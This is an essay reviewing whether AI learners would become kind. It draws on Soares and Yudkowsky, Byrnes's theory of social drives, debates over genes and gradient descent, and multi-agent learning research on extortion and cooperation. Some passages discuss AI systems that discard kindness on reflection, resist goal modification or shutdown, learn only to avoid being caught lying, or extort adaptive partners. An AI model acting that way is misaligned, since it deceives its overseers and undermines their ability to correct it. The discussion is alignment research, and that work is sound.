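People may wince when they see a stranger drop a rock on his own toe. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that our ancestors learned to predict each other by using their own brains as a model, and that the feelings they imagined in others never became fully separate from their own. This method works because human brains are much alike. An AI doesn't have a human nervous system, so it has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself.

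Millidge starts from a similar idea but reaches the opposite conclusion. He expects learners in general to share concepts between themselves and others to save storage and data. But sharing concepts saves little if the learner has little in common with the others.

In the two-weight model, the girl at first reacted half as strongly to her friend's injury as to her own, but she would react less if the injuries had less in common. Suppose her own injury has k features in common with her friend's and m features that only her own injuries have. If all the weights start at 0 and change together, each settles at −1/(k + m), and her first estimate when her friend gets hurt is −k/(k + m). This is 0 with k = 0, and only −0.1 with k = 1 and m = 9. The correction that Byrnes describes would then gradually remove even that small reaction.

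Soares uses empathy as one example of how two minds can respond differently to the same rewards because they work differently inside. He does not claim that an AI could never have empathy. In the supplement's analogy, someone who had seen only living arms might expect every arm to need blood, since blood delivers the energy, but a robot arm runs on electricity.

One reader answered that if empathy depends on using the same circuits to model others and oneself, designers can make this a requirement. The reader also expected AI developers to make similar choices anyway, because shared circuits are an easy shortcut. This expectation is weaker than the proposal, because the shortcut is easy only for a learner that resembles the people it models.

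This is the easiest of Soares's claims to test. Researchers could build learners that differ only in how much their models of themselves overlap with their models of others, let them interact for a long time, and see which ones help others even when it leaves them worse off. Soares would expect learners with more overlap to show more empathy. Millidge would expect a good deal of overlap to develop without anyone designing it, while Byrnes would expect the overlap to make no lasting difference unless something else rewarded concern for others.

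### Genes and gradient descent

Most current AI systems learn by gradient descent. After each batch of examples, this procedure calculates how a small change in each parameter, or adjustable number, would have affected the system's answers, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to improve those answers. Natural selection can change a brain only by changing the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, or about 750 megabytes at two bits per base, and much of it is repetitive.

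Yudkowsky and Soares think the limit on how much genes can encode helped to make people honest. Our ancestors needed to look like good friends before they could work out when a lie was safe. A complete guide to lying would not have fitted into a handful of genes, and genes that made people real friends were a simple way to make them convincing ones. Gradient descent can store a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so it needs that simple solution less. A system can also learn to predict what friends say to each other without becoming friendly, just as it can learn to predict drunken talk without being drunk.

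Animals and language models also learn under different pressures, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, considers the most important difference between them. An animal may die if it fails at any of many tasks, while a language model can stay in use even if it fails at counting letters.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that greater capacity can also help. People have bred dogs for a long time, but a dog's genome still does not contain the concept of an ideal companion for humans. Gradient descent is much better at teaching a network concepts of this complexity. A developer who rewards kindness may therefore get closer to real kindness than a breeder could, provided the rewards distinguish it from a good imitation.

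Defenders of shard theory also argue that gradient descent resembles a child's learning more than it resembles evolution. A child gets far more information from experience than from her genes, easily enough to learn when a lie is safe, yet many children grow into fairly honest adults. If the small size of the genome explains this, it must do so through the drives and biases that children start with. Researchers could test whether a learner's size affects its honesty by training learners with different numbers of parameters on the same social tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares should expect the small ones to become reliably honest more often, and the large ones to lie more often when lying is safe.

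Evolution also made humans selfish, which complicates any comparison with artificial learners. Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, has argued that AI systems will undergo natural selection and so acquire drives for dominance and self-preservation. Boudry and Friederich dispute this in *The Selfish Machine*, arguing that a process can meet the minimum conditions for natural selection and still differ greatly from the evolution of animals. If they are right, artificial learners need not inherit our selfishness, just as they need not inherit our kindness. A learner with neither could still be indifferent to people.

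### What would survive reflection

Soares argues that even if a learner becomes somewhat kind, it may not stay kind once it begins to examine its goals and resolve the conflicts among them. He imagines an AI that is kind when it thinks about particular people but recommends ruthless moves when it thinks about game theory in general. On reflection, it might favor the game theory, remove its kindness and use other tools for the purposes its kindness had served.

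In another of Soares's examples, an AI notices that it is kind only to people who are smiling in front of its camera. A person in its position might decide that distant people matter too, but the AI might decide to discard its kindness altogether. He thinks people's behavior is similarly sensitive to how they reflect. Someone who greatly enjoys sneering at a rival group may have a slight doubt about it, and may eventually act on the doubt even though the pleasure was much stronger. Soares concedes that each of his AI examples is implausible taken alone, but he uses them to argue that small differences in how a mind reflects can make large differences in how it behaves.

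A simple calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose an AI gives a weight of 0.8 to people it can see and 0.1 to everyone else, then replaces both with their average, weighted by how often it deals with each group. If a fraction p of its dealings are with people it can see, the new weight is 0.1 + 0.7p. The AI helps people only if their weight is above 1/2, so p must be above 4/7. At p = 0.5 it stops helping anyone, and at p = 0.6 it helps everyone, but a change from 0.2 to 0.3 doesn't affect whom it helps. Soares's examples show only that minds could be this sensitive to small differences. Because such differences matter only near the threshold, one of his readers asked for a separate argument that minds generally are this sensitive.

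In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind uses its current preferences to decide what to prefer in future. People have discovered that natural selection shaped them to spread their genes, but they still prefer raising a few children they love to spending their lives in sperm or egg donor clinics. An AI could likewise understand exactly what its makers wanted without wanting it too. In *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they add that an AI will correct whatever it regards as a flaw, so any progress its developers had made might disappear "in an afternoon".

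By the same principle, a mind that already values kindness will protect it. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* gives the example of Gandhi, who does not want people to die and so refuses a pill that would make him want to kill them. Omohundro (2008) argued more generally that almost all self-improving systems will protect their goals from modification. A reader of Soares's essay argued similarly that an agent that values altruism, and approves of valuing it, will try to avoid resolving its conflicts in ways that would foreseeably weaken its altruism.

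The remaining dispute is whether the agent approves of its kindness before it starts changing itself. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a mind can have an impulse without being fond of it. An AI with an urge to explore might replace it with a calculation of how useful new information would be, and feel no loss. It could replace its kindness too if it regarded kindness only as a habit that helps to win allies.

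*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) calls a property reflectively stable if an AI preserves it when given the choice to modify itself. It reports that early research failed to find reflectively stable goals that left an AI indifferent to being shut down. This does not show that kindness would be unstable, because kindness can be one of the things an AI wants, while indifference to shutdown tends to conflict with whatever else it wants.

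Self-modification may also be less common than the supplement assumes. Yudkowsky and Soares write that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most would have good reasons not to, because an improved version would threaten the original the way smarter-than-human AI threatens people. Reluctance to become smarter would remove one occasion for large changes, but an AI could still reconsider its goals without becoming smarter.

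As a matter of logic, a mind that judges changes by its current goals will tend to keep those goals, but only evidence can show whether a real learner would keep its kindness in this way. If Soares is right, learners that behave almost alike before they reflect will often behave very differently afterwards. His critics expect learners that approve of their own kindness to refuse changes that would weaken it. A fair test needs learners that can alter their own motives. The closest examples so far are people, who can do so only to a limited extent. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that reflection makes some people kinder, and arguably the wiser ones more often. They attribute this to motives those people already had, and see no reason to expect a serial killer to become kinder by becoming more intelligent.

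## The view that inborn social drives do the work

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, agrees with Soares that intelligence alone will not make a learner kind, but he is more hopeful about finding out what makes people kind. He thinks the human reward function includes social drives as well as the ones that make food pleasant and injuries painful, and that children learn kindness because these social drives keep rewarding it. If he is right, researchers may one day describe the drives precisely enough to program them.

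Byrnes thinks that without such drives, indifference to other people is the default and needs no explanation, just as it needs none that hardly anyone cares whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves. Growing up around people does not change this by itself. People live among pocket calculators and learn to use and repair them, but never feel close to them. Byrnes expects a learner without social drives to treat people the same way.

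Byrnes also argued that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and other board games by playing against copies of itself, would not have learned kindness from playing against others. A commenter objected that in Go one player can win only if the other loses. The commenter thought that if the other player just wanted to see a smiley face of black stones on the board, AlphaZero would learn to pursue its own goal while leaving room for its partner's. Byrnes replied that AlphaZero would learn to predict the partner's moves, but would have no reason to accommodate the partner unless the partner could take revenge. He compared this to a craft brewer and her yeast, which do well together without kindness on either side.

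The commenter may be right about cooperation, but Byrnes's claim concerns what the learner does once the partner is no longer useful.

### A brain in two parts

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and the amygdala, starts with largely random connections and builds up everything a person knows. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits, including the innate drives.

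*Social drives 1* (2025), a later essay by Byrnes, distinguishes drives from desires, which are about learned concepts such as a nap or world peace. A girl's desire for her friend to be happy, for example, lasts only if some drive keeps rewarding it.

A theory of social drives has to explain how a circuit built by the genes can react to the right learned thoughts, which Byrnes calls the symbol grounding problem. This is hard to explain because a girl's knowledge that her friend is sad consists of activity in cells that acquired this meaning as she learned, and nothing labels them as the cells for a friend's sadness. Hearing that Xiu finds you cute and hearing that Fang does are very similar as data, yet the two can feel entirely different.

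### How a friend's pain could reach the reward function

Byrnes's answer begins with crude detectors. Some part of the brainstem probably reacts to small skittering shapes, which makes it a spider detector, although it also fires for centipedes and misses some spiders that sit still. Byrnes thinks nearly all animals have similar detectors for conspecifics, or members of their own species. In humans, these detectors react to things like faces, voices and ways of walking, and any of them can switch on a signal he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag.

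The next component is a short-term predictor that learns which thoughts usually come just before a signal in the Steering Subsystem. Those thoughts can then trigger the signal too. This is why someone may tense up when she hears there is a spider behind her. In the same way, the flag can switch on when the girl thinks about her friend while alone at home.

A predictor could easily learn the wrong thing. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, they might learn to dread Taylor Swift. Byrnes thinks the brainstem prevents this by forcing their attention onto the spider, which ends the daydream before the predictor learns. He thinks the brainstem also controls when some predictors learn. For example, a predictor that uses visual input might update only while the person is looking at something, and keep predicting without updating while they imagine things.

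If the girl's friend cuts his hand, for example, his face and voice switch on the flag, which turns her attention away from her own body's signals for a fraction of a second. Her concept of pain usually follows those signals, but now it follows her thoughts about her friend and becomes active. A predictor that learned from her own injuries then sends a pain signal to the Steering Subsystem. Because the flag is on, that signal can count as information about somebody else. A learned link between her friend and pain is enough for this, so she doesn't have to imagine the scene from his point of view.

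This would protect her reaction from the correction that Byrnes raised against Millidge. In the two-weight model, that correction gradually moved the weight a from −1/2 to 0. If the weights change only while she attends to her own body, her friend's injury still produces an estimate of −1/2, but a stays at −1/2 however many of his injuries she sees.

Her reaction must also be a real punishment, or the rest of her brain would learn to ignore it. Byrnes compares a visible spider with one that is nearby but hidden. If only the visible spider brought punishment, a person could close her eyes, feel better and learn that hidden spiders are fine. In his model the predictors feed into the reward function, so the thought of a hidden spider stays unpleasant and she keeps avoiding the spider. For the same reason, the thought of a friend in pain can still hurt when the friend is far away.

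The Steering Subsystem has signals for pain, body temperature and goosebumps but none for saxophones, so knowing that a friend is looking at one cannot directly trigger a drive. Byrnes expects social drives to respond to what other people seem to feel, and only indirectly to what they see or think.

### Compassion and spite

Two more signals determine how the girl reacts to her friend's pain. One places him on a scale from friend to enemy. A friend's pleasure is rewarding and his pain is punishing, while for an enemy it is the other way round. The other signal is a brief jump in arousal, or alertness, when she notices him, which reflects how much the encounter matters to her. Byrnes draws this "compassion / spite circuit" as a diagram, but a simple product captures its main features:

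reward = f × s × p

Here p is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, f is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and s is the size of the jump in arousal. Suppose the cut hand makes p = −0.8. If the boy is a friend (f = 1) and s = 0.6, the girl's reward is −0.48, so she has a reason to help. If he is a rival (f = −1), the same injury gives her a reward of +0.48. If he is someone she hardly notices (f = 1, s = 0.05), her reward is only −0.04.

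In the donation game, f × s serves as the weight w, so the girl helps her friend, for whom it is above 1/2, but not the boy she hardly notices. The weight can also be negative. At −0.6, she would give up 1 to make her rival lose more than about 1.67, which a player indifferent to him would never do.

Byrnes has not worked out everything that determines f. He suggests that someone who brings good things, such as food when we are hungry, gradually comes to count as a friend, and he assumes that many other circuits contribute. Ordinary learning thus strongly influences whom people care about, even if the capacity to care is inborn.

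*Social drives 1* sorts the rewards from this circuit into four kinds.

| | Other person is thinking about her | Other person is not thinking about her |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Approval: she wants him to like and admire her | Sympathy: she wants him to be happy |
| Enemy | Provocation: she wants to pick a fight | Schadenfreude: she wants him to suffer |

The desire for approval doesn't require a separate circuit. Eye contact strongly activates the girl's detectors, and someone who looks her in the eye is usually thinking about her. Many of the feelings she picks up from other people are therefore about her, so she learns to want people to be pleased with her.

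Byrnes thinks people can also get a little of this reward by imagining how they look to others, and that they may do so thousands of times a day. This habit may keep someone honest when nobody will find out, because a friend's disapproval is unpleasant even to imagine. It also complicates the test for kindness that removes the prospect of further rounds, since a player who still helps in the last round may care about her partner, or she may enjoy picturing what her friends would think of her.

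Sympathy does not always lead to help. A girl who feels bad because her friend is suffering can end the feeling by helping him, but she can also look away, start to see him as an enemy, or persuade herself that he is fine. Byrnes finds it less puzzling that people look away than that they ever keep looking. He suggests that they keep looking because they like to think of themselves as compassionate, and because love and anxiety hold their attention.

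The arousal signal may explain why some people seem to lack concern for others. If a person's arousal hardly ever jumps, s is close to 0 and all four kinds of reward are weak, though hunger can be as strong as anyone else's. Millidge proposed that these people have a more general fault in how they learn from reward. Researchers could compare the two explanations by checking whether they learn normally from rewards and punishments that don't involve other people.

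### How much of the mechanism is conjecture

Byrnes regards the detectors, the short-term predictors and the two-part division of the brain as well established. He is fairly confident about the steps that involve attention, but he calls his specific examples of social drives speculative and "oversimplified at best". To his knowledge, nobody has found the neurons that distinguish friends from enemies. He guesses that they form two groups in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other, as the neurons for hunger and fullness do.

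Experiments on rats give the theory some indirect support. In one that Byrnes cites, rats in a T-shaped maze chose the arm that helped another rat. In another, rats freed a trapped rat only when they felt friendly towards it, which fits the idea of a friend-or-enemy signal. But Byrnes points out that a simpler drive could explain such results, such as finding it rewarding to hear other rats squeak happily. The proposed circuit would also produce spite, but he found no evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they hate.

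Byrnes has revised the theory several times. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022) offered only examples of the kind of mechanism to look for. He once thought people wanted admiration from those they admired, but by 2024 he thought the apparent stakes mattered more. In June 2026 he added a note to an older essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, advising people not to bother reading it. He still calls the latest version of the full theory, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), "a sketch" in its title.

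Byrnes suggests looking for the conspecific flag by finding a face detector in the brainstem, tracing where its signals go, and studying each destination. He also thinks researchers could have a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain within years. If they found the flag, they would still have to show that it changes what the animal wants.

### What the genes can point to

Alex Turner's argument about the genome explains why Byrnes needs such an indirect mechanism. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. They expect it to form a concept of a tree, but before training they don't know which of its internal settings will represent that concept, so they can't yet write a program that finds it and rewards the AI for it. Turner thinks the genome faces the same difficulty with death, family or cheating on a partner. People learn these concepts, and different people may store them in different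 cells, so genes may be unable to locate the idea of death and wire it to fear.

Turner argues against the idea that concepts form in similar enough places relative to one another for an inborn circuit to find the concept of a person. People who are blind from birth use parts of their brains quite differently from sighted people, so a circuit that checked the usual place would miss the concept in a blind child, who would then lack whatever concern for others the circuit produced. Since blind people do care about others, Turner concludes that no such circuit is important to human kindness, and that probably none exists.

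Turner accepted that evolution might have found another way for genes to detect such thoughts, but put the chance below 4 percent. He raised his estimate to about 8 percent after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3 percent. These numbers are personal guesses, and even if they are right, they apply only to genes that act directly on a learned concept.

The genome can still influence values by other means. The nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places, so genes can connect them to a crude detector that makes a baby's face rewarding. Genes also set the brain's large-scale wiring, which leads each region to learn certain kinds of pattern, and they can affect how fast a region learns. Drives can also change with age, as the sex drive does at puberty.

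A crude inborn detector can work well if it operates at the right time. A newly hatched duckling will follow a large moving object that it sees soon after hatching. The detector is too simple to recognise a duck, but at that age the object is nearly always the duckling's mother, and the duckling quickly learns what she looks like. A commenter on Turner's essay argued that evolution generally solves the problem this way, with a simple inborn circuit that selects the right learned circuit at the right moment and then lets it take over. The method fails in unusual surroundings, where a duckling may follow a farmer instead of its mother.

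Another commenter pointed out that animals regulated their bodies and avoided danger before they had complex brains. Genes could attach new learning to these old bodily signals without finding any concept. The signals alone carry no information about anyone else's body, and Byrnes's conspecific flag would fill this gap.

### What heritable values show

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks that arguments like Turner's underestimate what genes can do. He objects that the genome does not need to examine a finished spine or retina to build one. Different genes build slightly different versions, and the genes behind the better ones spread. Miller says that if Turner's argument worked, it would also show that complex organs could not evolve.

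Quintin Pope replied that he and Turner were making a narrower point. A fixed circuit has trouble finding a concept within the brain's learned model of the world, which limits the ways genes can shape values but not how much genes matter. He argued that the spine is a poor comparison because it grows in a predictable place.

Miller's other main objection concerns heritability, the share of the variation in a trait across a population that is due to genetic differences. Human values are heritable, and the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise between childhood and adulthood. Miller argued that shard theory predicts a fall, because it holds that genes set up a few simple rewards before birth and experience then forms people's values. He added that studies find genetic influence on structure and function throughout the brain, not only in the regions that handle reward.

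Byrnes accepts the evidence from twin studies but draws a different conclusion. He thinks people with similar reward functions will tend to settle gradually into similar ways of living. He imagines a girl, Alice, whose drives would make authoritarian politics attractive to her. She won't support it as a child if she has never come across it, but by adulthood she will probably have heard the arguments and found them appealing.

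A value can become more heritable as people get more chances to follow their inborn drives. Suppose the strength of a value is kG + E, where G is the strength of an inborn drive, k is larger for people who have had more chances to follow it, and E is the effect of experience. If G and E vary independently, each with a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely people differ), the heritability of the value is k²/(k² + 1). Children have had few chances to follow their drives, so k might be 1/2 for them, which gives a heritability of 0.2. If k is 2 for adults, heritability is 0.8, four times as high, even though the genes specify only the drive and not the value.

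Heritability can also be low for something genes specify. Genes make people grow two legs, but most people with fewer lost one through accident or illness, so the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero. Likewise, if everyone had the same inborn drive towards compassion, twin studies could not detect it. Twin studies help explain why some people are kinder than others, but the question here is largely why nearly everyone is kind to somebody.

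Byrnes also argues that if caring about status were just a good idea that any learner would discover, people who grow up in the same culture should all learn it. Some of them care about it much more than others, so he suspects an inborn drive that varies in strength. He admits that this is only a rule of thumb. Two children in the same town may care about status to different degrees because seeking it worked for only one of them.

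### Writing a social reward function

If Byrnes is right, an AI that learns mainly from reward will care about people only if somebody gives it a reward function that makes it care. He makes an exception for today's language models, which he thinks behave acceptably mostly because they learned to imitate people.

*We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) argues that hardly anyone works on designing reward functions. The reward function is a tiny part of a program, but changing a plus to a minus in AlphaZero's would train it to lose. The article says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what to reward and the rest on how to maximise reward.

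If programmers train an AI by rewarding good behaviour and punishing bad behaviour, they can punish only the lies that someone catches, so the AI may learn just to avoid getting caught. In a thought experiment from *Reward Function Design* (2025), a supernatural being offers Byrnes a bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that will destroy a planet of peaceful aliens. He would refuse even though the aliens are too far away for anyone ever to find out, because the thought of their suffering is unpleasant in itself. To give an AI a similar motive, designers would need a reward function that depends on what the AI is thinking as well as on what it does.

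Designers might also need to pause some of the system's learning. Byrnes believes people learn compassion when others are present and mostly do not unlearn it when alone. If that learning never paused, people would gradually discover that they could wrong an absent friend without feeling bad.

Human social drives suggest that a suitable reward function is possible, but copying them exactly would give an AI envy and spite along with compassion. It might also give the AI a drive to be feared, which Byrnes suspects humans have. Designers could try to leave out spite by keeping f positive for everyone, and the AI could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims. But in Byrnes's model, a learner reads other people's feelings with predictors trained on its own feelings, so an AI that had never felt spite might misread it in people. He thinks designers may therefore have to include a little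 spite, perhaps only during training.

Simulated evolution could search for a reward function instead, but Byrnes expects this to take too much computation, and thinks people might do better to write the function themselves once they understood the drives. They would still have to find the right strength for each drive. Sympathy alone, for example, gives a person some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, but in most people the wish for approval outweighs it. Byrnes sees no way to find the right balance except by trial and error, and an AI that passed its trials could still behave differently outside them, for example if it had learned compassion for the AIs it trained with but not for humans.

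## The view that self-interest is enough among partners who adapt

Byrnes hopes to make an AI kind by writing concern for others into its reward function. Other researchers leave the reward function selfish. They argue that a player who wants only its own payoff will come to cooperate if its partners are learning too, because it then has to consider how its actions will change their later behaviour. If this is right, living among people who adapt could explain a good deal of human cooperation without any evolved concern for others. But the players in these experiments don't care about each other, so the view can explain kindness only if much of what we call kindness is far-sighted self-interest.

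### Reckoning with a partner who learns

A naive learner looks for the policy that would earn the most reward given how its partner behaves now. It ignores how the partner will change in response, and two naive learners in a repeated donation game usually drift into mutual defection. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed LOLA, a method in which a learner looks for the policy that will earn the most reward after the partner has learned from it.

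Let θ1 and θ2 stand for the numbers that determine the two players' policies, and V1 for the first player's expected payoff. A naive learner adjusts θ1 to increase V1(θ1, θ2). A LOLA learner, in the notation of *LOQA* (2024), adjusts θ1 to increase

V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2)

where Δθ2 is the change that the second player is about to make in pursuit of its own payoff. That change depends on how the first player behaves, so the first player can choose θ1 partly for its effect on Δθ2. Researchers call this shaping: acting so as to change what a co-player learns to do.

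Suppose Ann and Ben play a long donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Ben cooperates in 45 percent of rounds. Ann cooperates only in the round after Ben has cooperated, and then with probability r. If Ben's rate of cooperation is y, Ann averages (2 − r)y per round and Ben averages (2r − 1)y. If Ann is naive, she assumes Ben's rate will stay at 45 percent and chooses r = 0, which would earn her 0.9 per round. But Ben then loses 1 each time he cooperates, so he learns to cooperate less.

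Suppose one step of learning changes Ben's rate by a quarter of what he gains each time he cooperates, or 0.25(2r − 1). If Ann returns no favours (r = 0), his rate falls to 0.2 and she earns 0.4. If she returns four favours out of five (r = 0.8), his rate rises to 0.6 and she earns 0.72. If she returns every favour (r = 1), she earns 0.7. A selfish Ann who thinks one step ahead therefore chooses r = 0.8, and both players do better than if she had ignored Ben's learning.

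Real LOLA learners choose among far more policies than Ann does. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that they learn tit-for-tat with high probability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Foerster and colleagues found that accounting for the partner's learning step was crucial to this result.

The method is flawed when both players use it, because each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. In *COLA* (2022), Timon Willi and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each player expects to shape the other without adapting in return. A LOLA learner also needs to know the parameters of its partner's policy, or estimate them from play.

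### How to profit from a partner who adapts

Ann's habit of returning four favours out of five is an example of what Press and Dyson (2012) called an extortionate strategy in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. They proved that a simple strategy can force an unfair division on the other player, even if the player using it remembers only the previous round. Game theorists had generally assumed this was impossible.

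Ann cooperates with probability 0.8 if Ben cooperated in the previous round and always defects if he defected, whatever she did herself. If Ben always cooperates, Ann cooperates in 80 percent of rounds. She averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 per round, and he averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

Ben still does best by cooperating. Each time he cooperates, he loses 1 but raises the chance that Ann will help him in the next round from 0 to 0.8, an expected gain of 1.6. He averages 0.3 if he cooperates half the time and 0 if he never cooperates. Whatever he does, Ann averages exactly twice as much. Press and Dyson also proved that a longer memory would not help him.

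Ann can make the division more or less unfair by changing r. The averages below are for a long game in which Ben always cooperates.

| Share of favours Ann returns (r) | Ann's average | Ben's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

At r = 0.5 Ben has no reason to cooperate, so a successful extorter must leave the victim some gain from cooperating. If the chance of another round is δ, Ben cooperates only when δr is above c/b. Tit-for-tat has r = 1, so it faces the same condition with δ alone above c/b.

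A player who improves by small steps tends to give in to an extorter. Press and Dyson simulated this with the usual payoffs, in which mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and mutual defection earns each 1. The extorter's strategy was fixed, while the adapting player changed its policy gradually, always in a direction that raised its own score. In all ten simulations they show, the extorter ended with 3.94 and the adapting player with 1.59. Many further simulations ended the same way, but Press and Dyson had no proof that every path of small improvements does.

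People also give in to extortion, at least from machines. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory games between people and extortionate or generous computer programs. Once people had time to learn, they cooperated about equally often with both kinds. Extortion earned more than generosity when the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs finished with a higher average than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may resist more when they think a person is cheating them, but anger at unfair treatment is a social motive that a purely self-interested player would not have.

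A self-interested player can still have a reason to resist. If Ben defects until Ann returns every favour, he gives up 0.6 per round and lowers her payoff by 1.2. He gains overall if she is learning and gives way soon enough. Press and Dyson compare the situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. If Ann has fixed her strategy, refusing only leaves Ben worse off. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that unbending players can bring about fairness. But *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* found that extorters resist such discipline when coming out ahead earns them something extra.

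### Why two extorters might start to cooperate

Extortion works badly against another extorter. Ann's strategy makes her average twice Ben's. If Ben uses the same strategy, his average must also be twice hers, which is possible only if both average 0. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that selection would not favour such strategies for long. But two extorters who are still learning may find a way to average more than 0.

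Suppose Ann and Ben each return favours with probability 0.8, and both cooperate in the first of 100 rounds. Cooperation soon dies out, because every lapse leaves the other player with no favour to return. Each cooperates about 5 times and finishes with about 5 points. If Ann alone returns every favour, she cooperates about 10 times and Ben about 9 times. She finishes with about 8 points and Ben with about 11, so she gains by becoming fairer, though he gains more. If Ben also returns every favour, they cooperate throughout and finish with 100 points each.

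Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found a similar progression in simulations with b = 2 and c = 1. Some of their players were learning-aware, meaning that they took into account how their partners changed from one game to the next. When these players trained only against naive learners, which did not do this, they learned to extort them, even if they started by always defecting. The policies they learned closely resembled those of Press and Dyson, while random policies did not. When two of these extorters then trained against each other, they became cooperative.

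Groups that contained both naive and learning-aware players from the start also reached cooperation. Mutual defection was not an equilibrium in these groups, because a player could always gain by rewarding naive partners for cooperating. Learning-aware players grouped only with each other did not escape mutual defection, because they had no naive partners whose learning they could observe. They therefore got no evidence that defecting makes later games worse or that rewarding cooperation benefits them.

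The same analysis helps explain LOLA. Meulemans and colleagues varied how many learning steps each LOLA player expected its partner to take. Both players cooperated when the number was small, but at twenty steps both earned little because each was trying to extort the other. When the researchers matched one of these extorting policies with a new naive learner, the policy extorted that learner too. Each LOLA player models its partner as a naive learner that starts with the partner's current policy. After one or two steps, this modeled learner still plays much like the real partner, an extorter that the player earns more by cooperating with. After twenty steps, the modeled learner has given in to extortion, so the player has no reason to stop extorting.

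Meulemans and colleagues also trained neural networks. Three-quarters of their training partners were naive, and the networks had to judge which ones from play alone. They learned to extort the naive partners and to cooperate with each other. Against naive partners, they defected little in the early games, while the partner was learning to cooperate, and more towards the end, when little time remained for defecting to hurt the networks.

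### Learners that adapt within a game

In those experiments the researchers decided in advance who would be naive. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether one player could fill both roles. Their players were neural networks that use the whole history of a game to choose each move. Such a network can adapt to a partner during a game without changing its internal settings, much as an experienced card player works out in the first few hands whether a stranger bluffs. Researchers call this in-context learning. Training, a slower kind of learning, changes the settings between games.

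Each game was a donation game of 100 rounds, again with b = 2 and c = 1. A learner played half of its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy depended only on the previous round, and its five probabilities of cooperating were chosen at random. The players were not told what kind of partner they had.

Weis and colleagues trained their players with two algorithms and rewarded each player only for its own payoff. A2C, a standard method, makes a move more likely if it turned out better than the network predicted. Predictive policy improvement (PPI), a new method, trains a network to predict how games will continue. Before each move, the network simulates the next 15 rounds for each option and shifts its choice towards the one with the higher predicted payoff. Both algorithms led to cooperation between learners across ten repetitions with different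 random starting points.

In a long game, constant cooperation earns more than constant defection against only about 7 percent of strategies drawn at random in this way, so the fixed strategies did not lead the players to cooperate by rewarding cooperation. Weis and colleagues trained players in separate stages to trace the strategies' less direct effect.

They first trained a PPI player only against fixed strategies. It learned to identify the strategy it faced and settle on the best reply within a single game, so it behaved like a very fast naive learner.

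Next they froze this player's settings and trained a new player against it. The new player learned to extort the frozen one, exploiting its readiness to adapt to draw it into cooperating on unfair terms. The PPI extorter earned about 0.9, slightly less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation, but still more than its partner. An A2C extorter earned about 1.25 against a frozen A2C partner.

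In the last stage they trained two extorters against each other. During a game, each extorter's behaviour pushed the other towards more cooperation. Training then reinforced this change between games, until both PPI players cooperated. Two A2C extorters also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five repetitions they later went back to defecting, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. This makes the step from extortion to cooperation the least secure part of their explanation, and the view depends on that step most.

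Training with mixed partners combines adaptation, extortion and cooperation in a single player. The player needs to adapt to partners with fixed strategies, which makes it open to extortion. Early in training, players tried to extort each other at the start of a game, and cooperation increased later in the same game.

Weis and colleagues ran two further experiments that each changed one feature of the training, and both ended in mutual defection. In one, they removed the fixed strategies, so the learners played only each other and had little reason to learn how to adapt to different partners. In the other, they kept the fixed strategies but told each player at the start what kind of partner it faced, by giving it the fixed strategy's five probabilities or marking the partner as another learner. The player could then use one policy for each fixed strategy and a separate one for learners. The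 policy for learners never had to adapt during a game, so a partner gained nothing by trying to shape it.

The second result makes it harder to explain human cooperation in this way. People usually know a good deal about their partners and often cooperate best with those they know, but here cooperation depended on players not knowing that their partner was a learner. The comparison is imperfect, because the label identified the partner only as a learner and gave no information about how it had treated others. A record of past conduct might have helped cooperation, even though this label harmed it.

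Meulemans and colleagues relied on partners who changed their policies between games. Weis and colleagues got the same result with partners who never learned, which suggests that varied partners matter because they force a player to stay adaptable. Needing varied partners is a weaker requirement than needing partners who learn, and it is easier to meet outside a laboratory. A child, for example, meets many kinds of people, some of whom hardly change however she treats them.

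Weis and colleagues think their result could extend to today's large AI models, which learn in context and train on very varied data. But they tested small networks on a single game, and for A2C they tuned the training settings for each experiment. The results show that selfish learners can learn to cooperate under suitable conditions, but not how often they would do so with untuned settings.

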